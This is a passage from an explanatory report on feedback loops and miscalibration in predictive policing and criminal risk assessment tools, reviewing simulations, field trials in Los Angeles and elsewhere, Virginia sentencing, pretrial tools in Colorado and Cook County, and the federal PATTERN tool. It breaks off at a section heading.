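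PredPol's gaps also grew faster on most measures, although the racial gap in police share usually changed fastest under the one-month map. Inequality between neighbourhoods changed most slowly under the long-memory map in six scenarios. By the last day, that map was the most accurate method in six scenarios, so a ranking based only on the end of the simulation would have been different.

The long-memory map probably changed slowly because it kept older records. The simulation began with a full record of earlier crimes, and some of these were still in the map's data on day 300. The one-month map had dropped them all after about a month and then used only crimes that simulated officers had detected or residents had reported.

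Accuracy tended to be higher when police were spread more evenly, partly because of the detection formula. Suppose two neighbourhoods have ten crimes each and the city has two officers. On average, the officers detect 7.5 crimes if they both go to the same neighbourhood and ten if they split up. Each additional officer in the same place adds less, so a method that concentrates police will usually miss more crime. The correlation was clearer with 400 officers than with 40, as expected if this explanation is right. Racial fairness had no clear relationship with accuracy.

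### When patrols moved towards white neighbourhoods

When the data included all crimes, patrols in most scenarios shifted over time towards Baltimore's white neighbourhoods. PredPol often gave mainly white areas such as Mount Vernon, Canton and Brooklyn a larger share of police than their share of crime, but it did the same for Sandtown-Winchester and Cherry Hill, which are mainly Black. When the data included only aggravated assaults, the neighbourhoods that most often received too many police were almost all Black, with Downtown an exception. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

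If Black neighbourhoods begin with more police and patrols drift towards white ones, the racial gap in policing will shrink to zero, which can look like progress, and then open in the other direction. In every scenario where the gap narrowed, patrols were moving towards the group that had started with fewer police, so a longer simulation might have shown the gap reopening in the other direction. Semsar and colleagues did not run one because real crime patterns also change over time, which would have made the effect of feedback harder to isolate.

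This result does not contradict the one from Oakland, because the two studies define true crime differently. Lum and Isaac compared patrols with a survey-based estimate of drug use, which showed that police had recorded far too much of the city's drug crime in a few areas. Semsar and colleagues compared patrols with Baltimore's own crime records. If police had recorded too much crime in Black neighbourhoods before 2019, the simulation would count the extra records as real crime and the extra patrols as fair. The simulation can therefore detect bias that develops after it begins, but not bias already in the records.

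The five simulations also differ in what patrols do to the data.

| Study | Source of true crime | Effect of patrols on the records |
|---|---|---|
| Lum and Isaac | Drug-use survey | 20% more crimes in flagged squares |
| Akpinar and colleagues | Victim survey | None |
| Brantingham | Mathematical formula | None |
| Chapman and colleagues | Mainly random crime | A higher share of crimes recorded |
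| Semsar and colleagues | Police records | Detected crimes added each day |

Unequal crime reporting explains the errors in the Bogotá simulation, but Semsar and colleagues assumed the same reporting rate for every neighbourhood in Baltimore. If reporting rates vary as much between Baltimore's neighbourhoods as between Bogotá's districts, the list of over-policed areas could change considerably.

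Some differences between results come from unstable simulations. In *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, Barman and Barman (2026) used a neural network to imitate past crime locations in Baltimore and Chicago and placed patrols at the points it generated. They divided the detection rate for Black residents by the rate for white residents, so 1 means equal rates. Baltimore's average ratio was 0.08 for 2018 and 15,714 for 2019. The second figure is so large because detection rates for white residents were close to zero in some months. In a separate test with the same 2019 data and the same number of officers, the ratio was 0.084. Results that vary this much are poor evidence about which group a real system would over-police.

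### Officers, deterrence and the true crime rate

All of these simulations simplify how officers behave. Chapman and colleagues assume that police always follow the forecast instead of using their own judgement. In the Baltimore formula, an officer is equally likely to notice a crime anywhere in the city. Semsar and colleagues acknowledge that real officers may be more alert in areas that a forecast has labelled dangerous, and so could record more crime there than the formula predicts.

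The simulations also assume that patrols do not prevent crime, although prevention is their main purpose. If patrols deter burglars, police will record fewer burglaries where they patrol, which could offset some of the extra crimes they discover. Akpinar and colleagues warn that a forecast might also wrongly direct officers away from a neighbourhood because their presence had reduced crime there.

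Simulations can give very different results when they include the effect of police on crime. *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026) describes a simulation in which officers move towards areas with more reported burglary, but receive the crime data after a delay. Police can keep burglary fairly steady when the delay is short, but with a moderate delay, burglary rises and falls in waves, and hot spots split and merge.

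No simulation can establish how strongly real patrols deter crime, because the researcher has to supply that number. The researcher also has to supply an estimate of the true crime rate, using a survey, police records or a formula. Surveys avoid some of the bias in police records, but a national survey may not describe Oakland, and people may not tell an interviewer about every crime they have committed or experienced. In field trials, such as the one in Los Angeles that Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used to test for bias in arrests, researchers can observe what real officers do with a forecast.

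## Trials and natural experiments with tools in use

A prediction tool can start a feedback loop only if officials act on it and their actions change the records. The simulations assumed both steps, but field studies can test them. The results differ between police and judges and by type of crime.

### Randomised patrol maps in Los Angeles

Atlanta's police tried PredPol in two zones in 2013. They extended it across the city after crime fell by 8% and 9% in those zones while rising elsewhere, according to the R Street Institute. Crime in the two zones might have fallen without PredPol. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which forecast officers used.

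Their trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. A crime analyst chose 20 boxes, each 150 metres square, as likely places for burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles during the next shift. The researchers used PredPol's aftershock formula to choose another 20. Each day officers received a map of one set of boxes, selected at random. The two maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds. The trial produced 510 test days across the three divisions, 249 with the algorithm's map and 261 with the analyst's.

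Commanders asked officers to visit the mapped boxes between calls, and officers logged an average of 617 minutes a day in the algorithm's boxes and 552 in the analysts', or about half an hour per box. In an earlier experiment in Philadelphia, officers on foot covered hot spots for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and those areas had 23% fewer crimes than comparable ones. Half an hour a day should have a much weaker effect on both crime and the records.

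Mohler and colleagues estimate that, at average patrol levels, the algorithm's map led to 4.3 fewer target crimes a week in each division, a 7.4% reduction from the roughly 58 expected without directed patrol. The estimate for the analysts' maps was about half as large and not statistically significant.

The 7.4% figure is weaker evidence than a randomised result, because it compares days when officers spent more time in the boxes with days when they spent less. The trial assigned the map at random, but not the patrol time. Officers visited boxes when they had no calls to answer, so they had more time on quiet days, which may have fewer burglaries for other reasons.

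Target crimes differed little between days when officers used the analyst's map and days when they used the algorithm's. Foothill division recorded 347 over 62 analyst days and 346 over 62 algorithm days. North Hollywood averaged 8.9 per analyst day and 8.7 per algorithm day. These figures do not refute the estimate, because both maps sent officers to likely crime locations and the expected gap between them is only about 4%, too small for a trial of this size to detect.

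Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, and three others sat on its advisory board. The research organisation RAND ran a separate randomised trial of a forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no meaningful drop in property crime, according to the R Street Institute. It is therefore well established that officers will follow a forecast when they have time, but much less certain that their visits prevent crime.

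### Who was arrested during the trial

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) counted arrests for all offences in the same trial. The figures for North Hollywood's algorithm days are scaled up to match its larger number of analyst days.

| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | All arrests, analyst days | All arrests, algorithm days |
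|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 1,016 | 1,092 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 1,614 | 1,531 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 2,840 | 2,702 |

Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled under the algorithm but hardly changed across whole divisions, so the forecasts affected the location of arrests more than their number.

The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. The evidence is fairly strong for whole divisions, which had more than 10,000 arrests, but weaker for the boxes. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of those arrested in the analyst's boxes and 76% in the algorithm's, but there were so few arrests that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of about 17.

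Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests in the boxes to the algorithm choosing places where more crime occurred. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same under both maps in two divisions, and in Foothill they were lower under the algorithm, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%. This adjustment has a weakness, because the crime count covered every type of offence, including those that officers find themselves. If officers who spend time in a box record more minor offences and make more arrests, both counts rise and the ratio between them can stay level.

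The study compared two ways of directing patrols, an algorithm and an analyst's map, both based largely on past crime. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ noticeably between the two. Brantingham and colleagues say their data cannot settle whether arrests under either method were fair.

The Los Angeles forecasts used reported crimes, not arrests, so the extra arrests could not directly affect the next day's map. Those arrests could still raise people's scores in court, where risk assessment tools count past arrests.

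### Deterrence and closer observation

Patrols can lower the number of recorded crimes by deterring crime, or raise it by discovering more crime. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how the police usually learn about the type of crime in question.

A hypothetical neighbourhood has 100 burglaries and 100 drug deals a month. Victims report 60% of the burglaries, and patrols discover none. Nobody reports the drug deals, and patrols discover 2% of them. The police then double their patrols, which cuts both offences by a tenth. Patrols now discover 1% of burglaries and 6% of drug deals.

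| | Actual crimes before | Recorded before | Actual crimes after | Recorded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 100 | 60 | 90 | 55 |
| Drug deals | 100 | 2 | 90 | 5 |

Both crimes have fallen by 10%, but the records show a fall in burglary and a rise of more than double in drug dealing. More generally, let *r* be the share of crimes that the public reports, *d* the share that only patrols discover, and *p* the share that extra patrols deter. If the extra patrols raise *d* to *d*′, recorded crime goes up when

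(1 − *p*)(*r* + *d*′) > *r* + *d*.

When *r* is large, even a modest deterrent effect outweighs a few extra discoveries. When *r* is close to zero, discovery usually dominates.

A forecast trained on drug records would therefore tend to send officers back to places they have already patrolled, as in Ensign and colleagues' urn model. A forecast trained on burglary reports could instead move officers away from a box because their patrols had reduced burglary there, the error that Akpinar and colleagues warned about.

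The Los Angeles trial gives weak evidence that patrols deterred crime and so lowered the crime counts in the algorithm's training data. In the Southwest division, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of target crimes on days when officers had the analyst's map, and 3.9% on days when they patrolled the algorithm's boxes. These percentages represent 46 and 38 crimes, so the difference could easily be due to chance. PredPol's formula did not account for police activity, and Mohler and colleagues suggest adding patrol times and locations to future models.

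### When a police force changed its list of crimes

In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) measured both effects in an American jurisdiction of more than a million people, which shared its data on condition of anonymity. Each shift, officers received maps of 24 PredPol boxes per district, with instructions to patrol the boxes between calls.

On 20 November 2019, the police added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes PredPol used for its daytime forecasts, which changed the boxes officers saw. The company's software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes officers received before the change with boxes they would have received afterward without it. The official in charge said the timing of the change was essentially random. The data cover 8,224 boxes and about 2.35 million combinations of box and shift, from May 2019 to March 2020. Jabri also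 controlled for each box's recent crime and for lasting differences between boxes.

The estimates below are per 1,000 boxes per shift. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, calculated from Jabri's standard errors.

| Outcome | Average in PredPol boxes | Estimated effect of sending the box to officers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crimes | 9.3 | −2.9 | −5.8 to −0.01 |
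| Calls about shots fired | 0.5 | +0.6 | +0.1 to +1.1 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 to +1.6 |

The estimated fall in serious crime is about 30%, but the interval runs from almost zero to about 60%. Crime also fell when Jabri included the eight surrounding boxes in the analysis, so offenders do not seem to have moved nearby. A second method compared boxes that narrowly made the list with those that narrowly missed it, and gave a larger fall of 64%. For this comparison, Jabri had to reconstruct PredPol's hidden scores with a neural network, and the stated margin of error does not include the uncertainty from that step.

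The force did not track its cars, so nobody knows how long officers spent in the boxes. Jabri treats the rise in calls about shots fired as a sign that they went there, because officers can report gunfire themselves and residents may be more willing to call when police are nearby. The evidence on traffic incidents is weaker but is consistent with officers finding more minor offences where they patrol.

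These estimates imply that feedback in this city would lead the next forecast to rate a patrolled box as safer. The forecast's inputs included calls about shots fired, which patrols raised by about 0.6 per 1,000 boxes, and most of the serious crimes, which patrols lowered by about 2.9, so a patrolled box would lose records on balance. A runaway loop like the one in the urn model is therefore unlikely here. The direction could have reversed if the police had trained the software on traffic incidents. Jabri also concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes go into the forecast.

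Jabri also looked at arrests by race. When officers received a box, arrests of white people for serious violence in that box and those around it fell by 68% compared with Jabri's estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Arrests of Black people rose by 24%, which was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two groups was (p = 0.02). Arrests in traffic incidents also shifted towards Black people (p = 0.05), while arrests for serious property crime showed no significant difference. With several offences, areas and groups to compare, one or two such results could arise by chance, and arrests were so rare that a few more or fewer could change the percentages substantially.

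Jabri's findings on race are compatible with those from Los Angeles. Brantingham and colleagues compared two kinds of directed patrol, whereas Jabri compared directed patrol with none. If sending officers to any high-crime box increases the Black share of arrests, an analyst's map and an algorithm's map could both have that effect, and a comparison between them would show no difference. The Los Angeles study also combined all offences, which could hide a shift in traffic arrests.

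### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges have more freedom than patrol officers to ignore a forecast, and the best evidence on how they use that freedom comes from Virginia. The state abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison space, it aimed to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The state's sentencing commission used a sample of 1,500 cases to build a points-based tool that predicted whether an offender would be convicted of a new felony within three years of release. From July 2002, courts statewide used it for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who would otherwise have faced jail or prison. Those who scored below a cutoff received a recommendation for an alternative punishment, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

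*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below the tool's cutoff for recommending diversion with people just above it, who were almost identical except for the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The tool therefore influenced sentences, but fewer than half of the people it marked for diversion avoided the usual sentence.

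Stevenson and Doleac estimated the tool's overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after its introduction. Higher-scoring defendants received longer sentences and lower-scoring defendants received shorter ones, so total incarceration for nonviolent offences stayed the same. There was no robust fall in reoffending. The published version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) likewise found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

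Age explains part of this. Young people had higher scores because they reoffend more often, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. The tool did not measurably affect racial disparities across the state, but disparities grew in the courts where judges responded to it most. One reason was that judges were more lenient to high-scoring white defendants than to Black defendants with the same scores.

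These results suggest that monitoring a tool by its totals can miss its effects. Someone looking only at Virginia's incarceration rate would have concluded that nothing had happened, although the mix of people behind bars had shifted. More high-scoring people were incarcerated, and more low-scoring people were in the community, where their later behaviour could enter the records.

Incarceration also changed the outcomes. Stevenson and Doleac used the cutoff to separate its effect from other differences and found that it reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. How much this would distort a new version of the tool depends partly on when the developer starts the three-year follow-up period. If it begins at sentencing, people in prison will look safe because they had little chance to offend. Virginia's developers started it at release, which removes this distortion but not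 any lasting effect of prison.

### Why the influence of a score can fade

Virginia's judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson saw a similar pattern in an earlier study of Kentucky, where a 2011 law made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits.

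When a tool's influence fades, it is harder to decide which records it affected. Cases from its first year may reflect the scores much more strongly than those from its fifth. Its influence also varies between courtrooms. *Judging Risk*, a study in the *California Law Review*, found that Virginia judges varied greatly in their use of risk assessment and were divided about its value. A statewide dataset will therefore combine records from courts where the tool changed many decisions with records from courts where it changed almost none.

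The reasons for the fading are uncertain. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges did not find the scores useful. Judges also have goals other than preventing crime, and may return to them once a reform is no longer new. Either way, the feedback from a tool can be unsteady even if a court keeps the tool for a decade.

### People who return to the Dane County trial

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly assigned whether the judge received Public Safety Assessment scores for a case or decided without them. This design isolates the effect of showing a judge the scores. Imai and colleagues analyzed first arrests and found that showing the scores had little overall effect on decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

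Using only first arrests discards information about people whom police arrest again, but including later arrests is a problem because researchers randomise the scores and not who is rearrested. Jiang, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) explain in *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* that the scores may influence the judge's first decision, which may then influence whether the person returns to court. The treatment under study may therefore partly determine who returns.

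This can mislead badly. In an invented example, judges see scores at every arrest for 500 people and never see them for another 500.

| | People at first arrest | Arrested a second time | Arrested a third time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always with scores | 500 | 100 | 40 |
| Never with scores | 500 | 150 | 45 |

In this example, the group with scores had fewer rearrests in total than the group without, 140 compared with 195. But among people arrested a second time, 40% of those with scores were arrested a third time, compared with 30% of those without. This second comparison makes the scores look harmful because they had kept some of the lower-risk people from coming back, so the people with scores who were arrested a second time were a smaller but riskier group.

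Jiang and colleagues deal with this by asking two separate questions. One is how much the scores matter at a given arrest, among people who would reach that arrest after a particular history of cases with and without scores. Because the trial draws again at random for each new case, researchers can compare people who share the same history. The other is how many bad outcomes a policy produces in total, starting from everyone's first arrest:

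*θ* = Σ E(*Y*<sub>*t*</sub> × *S*<sub>*t*</sub>).

Here *S*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if a person reaches arrest number *t*, *Y*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if a bad outcome follows that arrest, and both are otherwise 0. The sum runs over all arrests. In the example, the total is 0.28 per person with scores and 0.39 without, which correctly shows that scores reduce bad outcomes. To estimate this total from real data, researchers either combine a model of who is arrested again with a model of what happens to them, or reweight cases by the known chance of receiving each sequence of scores.

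This approach comes closer than a standard trial to addressing Laufer's concern about repeated assessments, since it can test whether a score at one arrest affects what happens at the next. But it cannot test the effects of retraining, because the scoring formula stays fixed.

### The later rounds of training

None of these studies followed a tool through successive retrainings to see whether its errors grew. The Los Angeles trial came closest in one respect, because the software refitted its model every morning on the previous 365 days of crime. But Mohler and colleagues were measuring accuracy and crime, and their design would have hidden a feedback loop. Crimes went into the same database whether officers used the algorithm's map or the analyst's that day, so patrols guided by the analyst's map also shaped the algorithm's later forecasts.

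The trial was also short. It ran longest in Southwest, at 239 days, so even on the last day there, about a third of the training window predated the trial. On average, 97% of the algorithm's boxes in Southwest reappeared the next day and 62% thirty days later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's boxes. A feedback loop could produce this persistence, but so could a model that relies on a year of data in an area where the streets with the most crime stay the same.

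Jabri's study finds, with some uncertainty, that patrols change the records that feed a forecast, but it does not track how the forecast's boxes then moved. Virginia's sentencing commission revised its tool in 2013, removing social factors such as employment. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that incarceration, sentence lengths, racial disparities or reoffending changed afterwards, but they did not test whether the old tool's influence had carried over into the new one.

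A direct test would need separate streams of data. For example, a police force could choose some districts at random, retrain the forecasting model for each on that district's own records, and keep the original model in the others. After several updates, researchers could compare both sets of forecasts with a victim survey, which does not depend on where officers had been. The same test would take longer in courts, because a new group of defendants must be released and followed for months or years before each round of retraining.

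## Predicted and actual outcomes after practice changed

Courts can check a tool they already use without waiting for several rounds of retraining. The developers know how often people with a given score missed court or committed new offences in the original data, and a court can count how often people with that score do so now. If the two rates differ, the tool is no longer calibrated for that score. Finding the cause is harder, because the place, defendants, release conditions and counting method may also differ.

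### Zombie predictions

Koepke and Robinson argued in 2018 that bail reform would make existing tools overestimate risk. A model trained on data from an older bail system has no data on defendants who received the help a reform provides, so it keeps scoring people as if the old system were still in place. Koepke and Robinson call the results "zombie predictions".

Text message reminders can reduce missed court dates by as much as 25%, according to studies cited in The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*. Suppose that 40 of every 100 defendants with a certain score missed court before a county began sending reminders. If reminders cut that by a quarter, 30 would miss court, but a tool based on the earlier records would still put the risk at 40%. A judge who detained everyone with a predicted risk above 35% would jail all 100, and the court would never see that their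 actual risk had fallen to 30%.

Reminders could also affect ranking, because they probably help people who forget their court dates more than people who intend to flee. A tool that gave both groups the same score would now group together people with quite different risks.

For the Public Safety Assessment's top failure-to-appear score, the projected rate was 40% and the actual rate was 30%, a gap of the same size as in the example. Reminders could account for the whole gap only if they worked as well as in the most favourable studies, and the two rates alone are not enough to tell whether they did.

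### The Colorado figures

The gap was much larger in Colorado. The Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest before trial. Its developers projected that 49% of people in the top risk category would miss court. Colorado's governor signed a bail reform in May 2013, and in 2014 the actual rate was 23% in Denver and 15% in Mesa County. Koepke and Robinson present the gap as an example of a zombie prediction.

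The dates only partly support this explanation. The developers released the tool in October 2012, seven months before the reform, and there was already a gap in 2013, when the reform could have affected only part of the year. Reminders alone would not be enough to explain the gap either, since a 25% reduction would lower the projected rate from 49% to about 37%.

The estimate may have been too high from the start. According to Stanford Law School (2019), the developers had data on 2,000 people booked into county jails but built the model on only 1,315 of them. If a tenth of those were in the top category, chance could have moved the 49% figure by about nine percentage points in either direction. That is too little to explain the gap, but developers also choose the questions and cutoffs that best separate people in their own sample, which tends to exaggerate the rate in the top category. The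 rate would then fall in any new sample, even without a reform.

Ten counties helped to create the tool, and an average across several counties may not fit any one of them. Denver and Mesa County were under the same state law in 2014, yet their rates differed by eight percentage points. The tool itself may also have lowered the rates, if its scores led to closer supervision or more selective release of people in the top category.

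The tool was therefore badly calibrated for the top category in both counties, but the reform is only one of several possible causes. Rates for a single category also cannot show whether the tool still ranked defendants correctly.

Colorado kept the tool for years after these results. The *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Study Final Report* (2020) describes how researchers tested the tool and built a revised version between January 2018 and June 2020. Pretrial officers in seven counties, including Denver and Mesa, piloted the revision, according to the University of Northern Colorado. In March 2021, Mesa County's chief judge cancelled a 2018 order on pretrial practice, citing the ACLU of Colorado's letter about the state's risk tools, *Dangerous, Misleading and Biased* (2020), but judges could still consider the county's pretrial reports.

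### The same score in Chicago, Kentucky and New Jersey

The Public Safety Assessment provides a broader test because many places use the same formula. In the data used to develop the tool, police rearrested 7% of people who had the highest violence score for a violent crime before trial. Among released defendants with a violence flag in Cook County, which includes Chicago, prosecutors charged about 1% with a new violent crime. The county's figures cover people released between October 2017 and December 2018. For the highest new-arrest score, the rate was 55% in the original data and 24% in Cook County.

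These errors affect how many people a judge would have to jail to prevent one offence. At a risk of 7%, detaining about 14 people would prevent one violent rearrest on average, while at 1% it would take 100.

The flag was clearly miscalibrated, but it still ranked defendants somewhat better than chance. About 0.5% of released defendants without the flag faced a new violent charge, and those with it had roughly twice that risk. The Appeal describes the two groups as virtually identical, which is fair in the sense that about 99% of each avoided such a charge. More than half of the defendants whom the county considered high-risk were never released before their cases ended, so this comparison covers only part of that group.

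The original data came from other jurisdictions, so the gap reflects a change of place as well as time. The Appeal also compared arrests in the original data with charges in Cook County, and not every arrest leads to a charge. A local reform may have contributed too. From September 2017, the county's chief judge required judges to use the least restrictive conditions that would protect people and get defendants to court. All the Cook County figures come from after that order, so there is no earlier local baseline for measuring its effect.

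Results from two states show how much the place matters.

| Place | Share of defendants released | Violent rearrests or charges among released people at highest assessed risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cook County | 84% | About 1% |
| Kentucky | 69% | 3% |
| New Jersey | 96% | 14% |

The Kentucky figure comes from a 2018 study, funded by Arnold Ventures, of more than 160,000 people released between July 2013 and December 2014. In that study, people with the flag had about three times the average rate of violent rearrest, so the tool still had some ability to rank people by risk. Until a reporter asked about it, the state's training materials had said that people with the flag were 17 times more likely to commit violence. A court spokesperson called that number a mistake.

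A spokesperson for New Jersey's courts suggested that release rates partly explain the differences. A place that releases nearly everyone will release more dangerous people, which should raise the rate of violence among those with the flag. This explanation fits New Jersey but not Cook County, which released a larger share of defendants than Kentucky but had a lower rate. Differences in policing, charging and the length of cases could also matter.

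Old data do not always overstate risk. New Jersey's 14% rate was twice the rate in the original data, even though the state released almost everyone.

Arnold Ventures replied that the tool works consistently everywhere and that counties can consider local conditions when deciding how to respond to each score. This is a reasonable defence of a tool that ranks people, but a county can't respond sensibly without knowing its own rates. Cook County sends judges quarterly reports on new criminal activity that include defendants' scores. Matthew DeMichele, who led the Kentucky study, doubted that many judges or prosecutors elsewhere knew their local rate of missed court dates.

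### Two generations in one city

The Chicago cohort study by Montana and colleagues avoids several of these problems. It compared people from the same city at the same ages, using the same state arrest records, and judges' bail decisions did not determine whose outcomes the researchers could see. The overprediction of 89% and 56% in the younger group is therefore the clearest evidence that social change alone can make a model outdated.

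The study began in the mid-1990s with a representative sample of children from Chicago neighbourhoods. Researchers visited the children's homes to record family circumstances, behaviour and self-control, and later matched the participants to Illinois arrest records up to 2020. To measure calibration, they plotted actual arrests against predicted probabilities and fitted a straight line through zero. A slope of 1 means the predictions are correct on average.

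For the older group, the slopes were 0.97 for the short list of risk factors and 0.99 for the longer one. For the younger group, they fell to 0.53 and 0.64. A slope of 0.53 means that police arrested about 53 people for every 100 the model predicted, so the model predicted about 89% more arrests than occurred (100/53 = 1.89).

A person's criminal record reflects their own behaviour and recent policing, so adding it to the models might correct the error. Neil, Sampson and Nagin had raised this question in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*. Montana and colleagues tested it by including arrests at age 17 or 18 and predicting arrests between 19 and 24. The slopes improved to 0.60 and 0.74, which still means overprediction of about 67% and 35%. Most court tools rely heavily on criminal history, so these figures are probably a better guide to those tools'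 error than the 89%.

The researchers also ruled out some simpler explanations. The models overpredicted arrests in every racial group, by 67% to 122% when they used the short list of factors. Leaving out drug arrests, which depend heavily on police priorities, made almost no difference. Adding more facts about participants' neighbourhoods did not help either.

Ranking also suffered, and the quarters of people that the two models rated riskiest overlapped by 53%. Some disagreement is normal, because two statistical methods can rank the same people differently. But when Montana and colleagues compared different methods and feature lists within the older group, the overlap was between 65% and 98%. The change of generation therefore caused more disagreement than the choice of method usually did.

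One reason is that family circumstances were linked to arrest differently in the two groups. Growing up with a single caregiver had no clear association with arrest in the older group, after adjusting for the other factors, but a strong one in the younger group. Family poverty was associated with more arrests in the older group but had no clear association with arrest in the younger group. A model trained on the older group would therefore give too little weight to single-caregiver upbringing and too much to poverty when predicting arrests in the younger group.

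The Harvard Gazette's *How social change brings bias to predictive models* explains that the older participants grew up with high crime and the war on drugs, while the younger ones came of age as crime fell and policing changed. In Chicago, the major types of arrest fell by at least two-thirds from the 1990s. Many of these trends have since levelled off or reversed, so a model trained on the years with the fewest arrests could underpredict arrests. Montana and colleagues conclude that the direction of the error cannot be known in advance.

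### People leaving federal prison

The federal prison system provides a partial test of whether similar errors appear among people with convictions. Under the First Step Act of 2018, it scores prisoners with PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. The tool has four versions, which separately predict any reoffending and violent reoffending for men and for women. Its scores place each person in one of four risk levels, from minimum to high. Eligible prisoners in the lower two levels can earn an extra five days of credit towards release for every 30 days of approved activities.

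The weights in the current version, 1.3, come from data on 150,592 people released between fiscal years 2009 and 2013, according to the Office of Justice Programs. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), a legally required annual review, tested this version on 40,293 people released in fiscal year 2019. In the table below, "any reoffending" means a rearrest or a return to federal custody within three years, and "violent reoffending" means a rearrest for violence.

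| Fiscal year of release | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2013 (training data) | 47.7% | 15.2% |
| 2014–2015 | 45.4% | 15.0% |
| 2016 | 44.5% | 14.6% |
| 2017 | 44.6% | 15.9% |
| 2019 | 44.8% | 17.2% |

The overall reoffending rate in 2019 was about 6% lower than in the training data, a far smaller change than between the Chicago generations. Violent reoffending rose by about 13%. If the tool has drifted, it could therefore overstate the overall risk of reoffending and understate the risk of violent reoffending.

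Steady totals are weaker evidence of calibration than they seem, because the mix of people leaving prison also changed. The share with the longest criminal histories rose from 13.4% in the training data to 17.0% in 2019, which would tend to raise scores, while the share under 26 fell from 14.3% to 8.2%, which would tend to lower them. A proper test would compare the old and new reoffending rates of people with the same score.

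The tool still ranked people well by their risk of reoffending. For the 2019 group, the AUCs for three-year reoffending ranged from 0.745 to 0.776 across the four versions. Among men, 9.6% of those rated minimum risk reoffended, compared with 31.4% at low risk, 58.9% at medium risk and 77.5% at high risk. Up-to-date information about each person also improved prediction. The AUC for any reoffending among men was 0.739 with scores from the start of their imprisonment and 0.775 with their last scores before release.

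The National Institute of Justice found worse calibration when it compared racial groups. Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, while Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. More than half of the Native American men rated minimum or low risk reoffended within three years. Black women were 7.9 points less likely to reoffend than white women with the same score.

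The overprediction for Black women increased from 6.9 points among people released in 2018 to 7.9 points among those released a year later. The overprediction for Black men also grew, while the one for Hispanic men shrank from about six points to just over four. The violence scores instead underpredicted for Black men, who were 4.9 points more likely to commit a violent offence than white men with the same score. Lowering all of Black men's scores would therefore correct the overprediction but worsen the underprediction of violence.

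The use of PATTERN cannot explain these results. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism*, the prison system began using it in January 2020, after everyone in the 2019 group had left. Most of the racial error probably comes from the tool's design, since the original version had similar errors when researchers tested it on people released in 2014 and 2015. Why the errors later worsened has not been established.

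PATTERN has also had errors unrelated to social change. For example, the original developers counted prisoners who started a programme as having completed it, and staff sometimes made mistakes when scoring people by hand. Version 1.3 corrected the data in 2021, but the developers fitted it to the same release years as before and kept the newer cases for testing.

### After the First Step Act

The gap appears much larger for later releases. *First Step Act* (Bhati, 2024), an analysis for the Council on Criminal Justice, examined 44,673 people released under the law between 2020 and January 2024. Of these, 9.7% were rearrested or returned to prison. Bhati estimated a rate of 21.5% for people released before the law with the same PATTERN risk levels and time since release. People released under the law had a lower rate at every risk level.

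If the comparison is sound, each risk level now corresponds to much less reoffending among people released under the law. The tool would then be miscalibrated for this group, though it could still rank its members well by risk. The cause could be the law, the pandemic or the selection of prisoners for release.

About 54% of those released under the law had completed at least one programme designed to reduce reoffending. Bhati doubts that the programmes alone more than halved the rate, partly because the pandemic slowed their introduction. The pandemic also disrupted police and courts, which could have reduced recorded arrests without changing behaviour. It affected both groups, but at different points after their release.

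Selection may matter more, because prisoners earn credits by taking part in programmes, so those who leave early may be more motivated than others at the same risk level. The levels are also broad. In predictions of any reoffending, men with scores from 6 to 39 all count as low risk, so one group's scores could be mostly near 10 and another's mostly near 35. Bhati had access only to published totals and could not compare people with the same score.

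PATTERN also influenced who was in this group, because its risk levels helped determine how quickly people earned credits. If a developer retrained the tool on these releases alone and found that low-risk people reoffended half as often as before, the new version might be accurate for prisoners who earn early release but greatly underestimate the risk for those who serve their full terms.

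## Regular retraining

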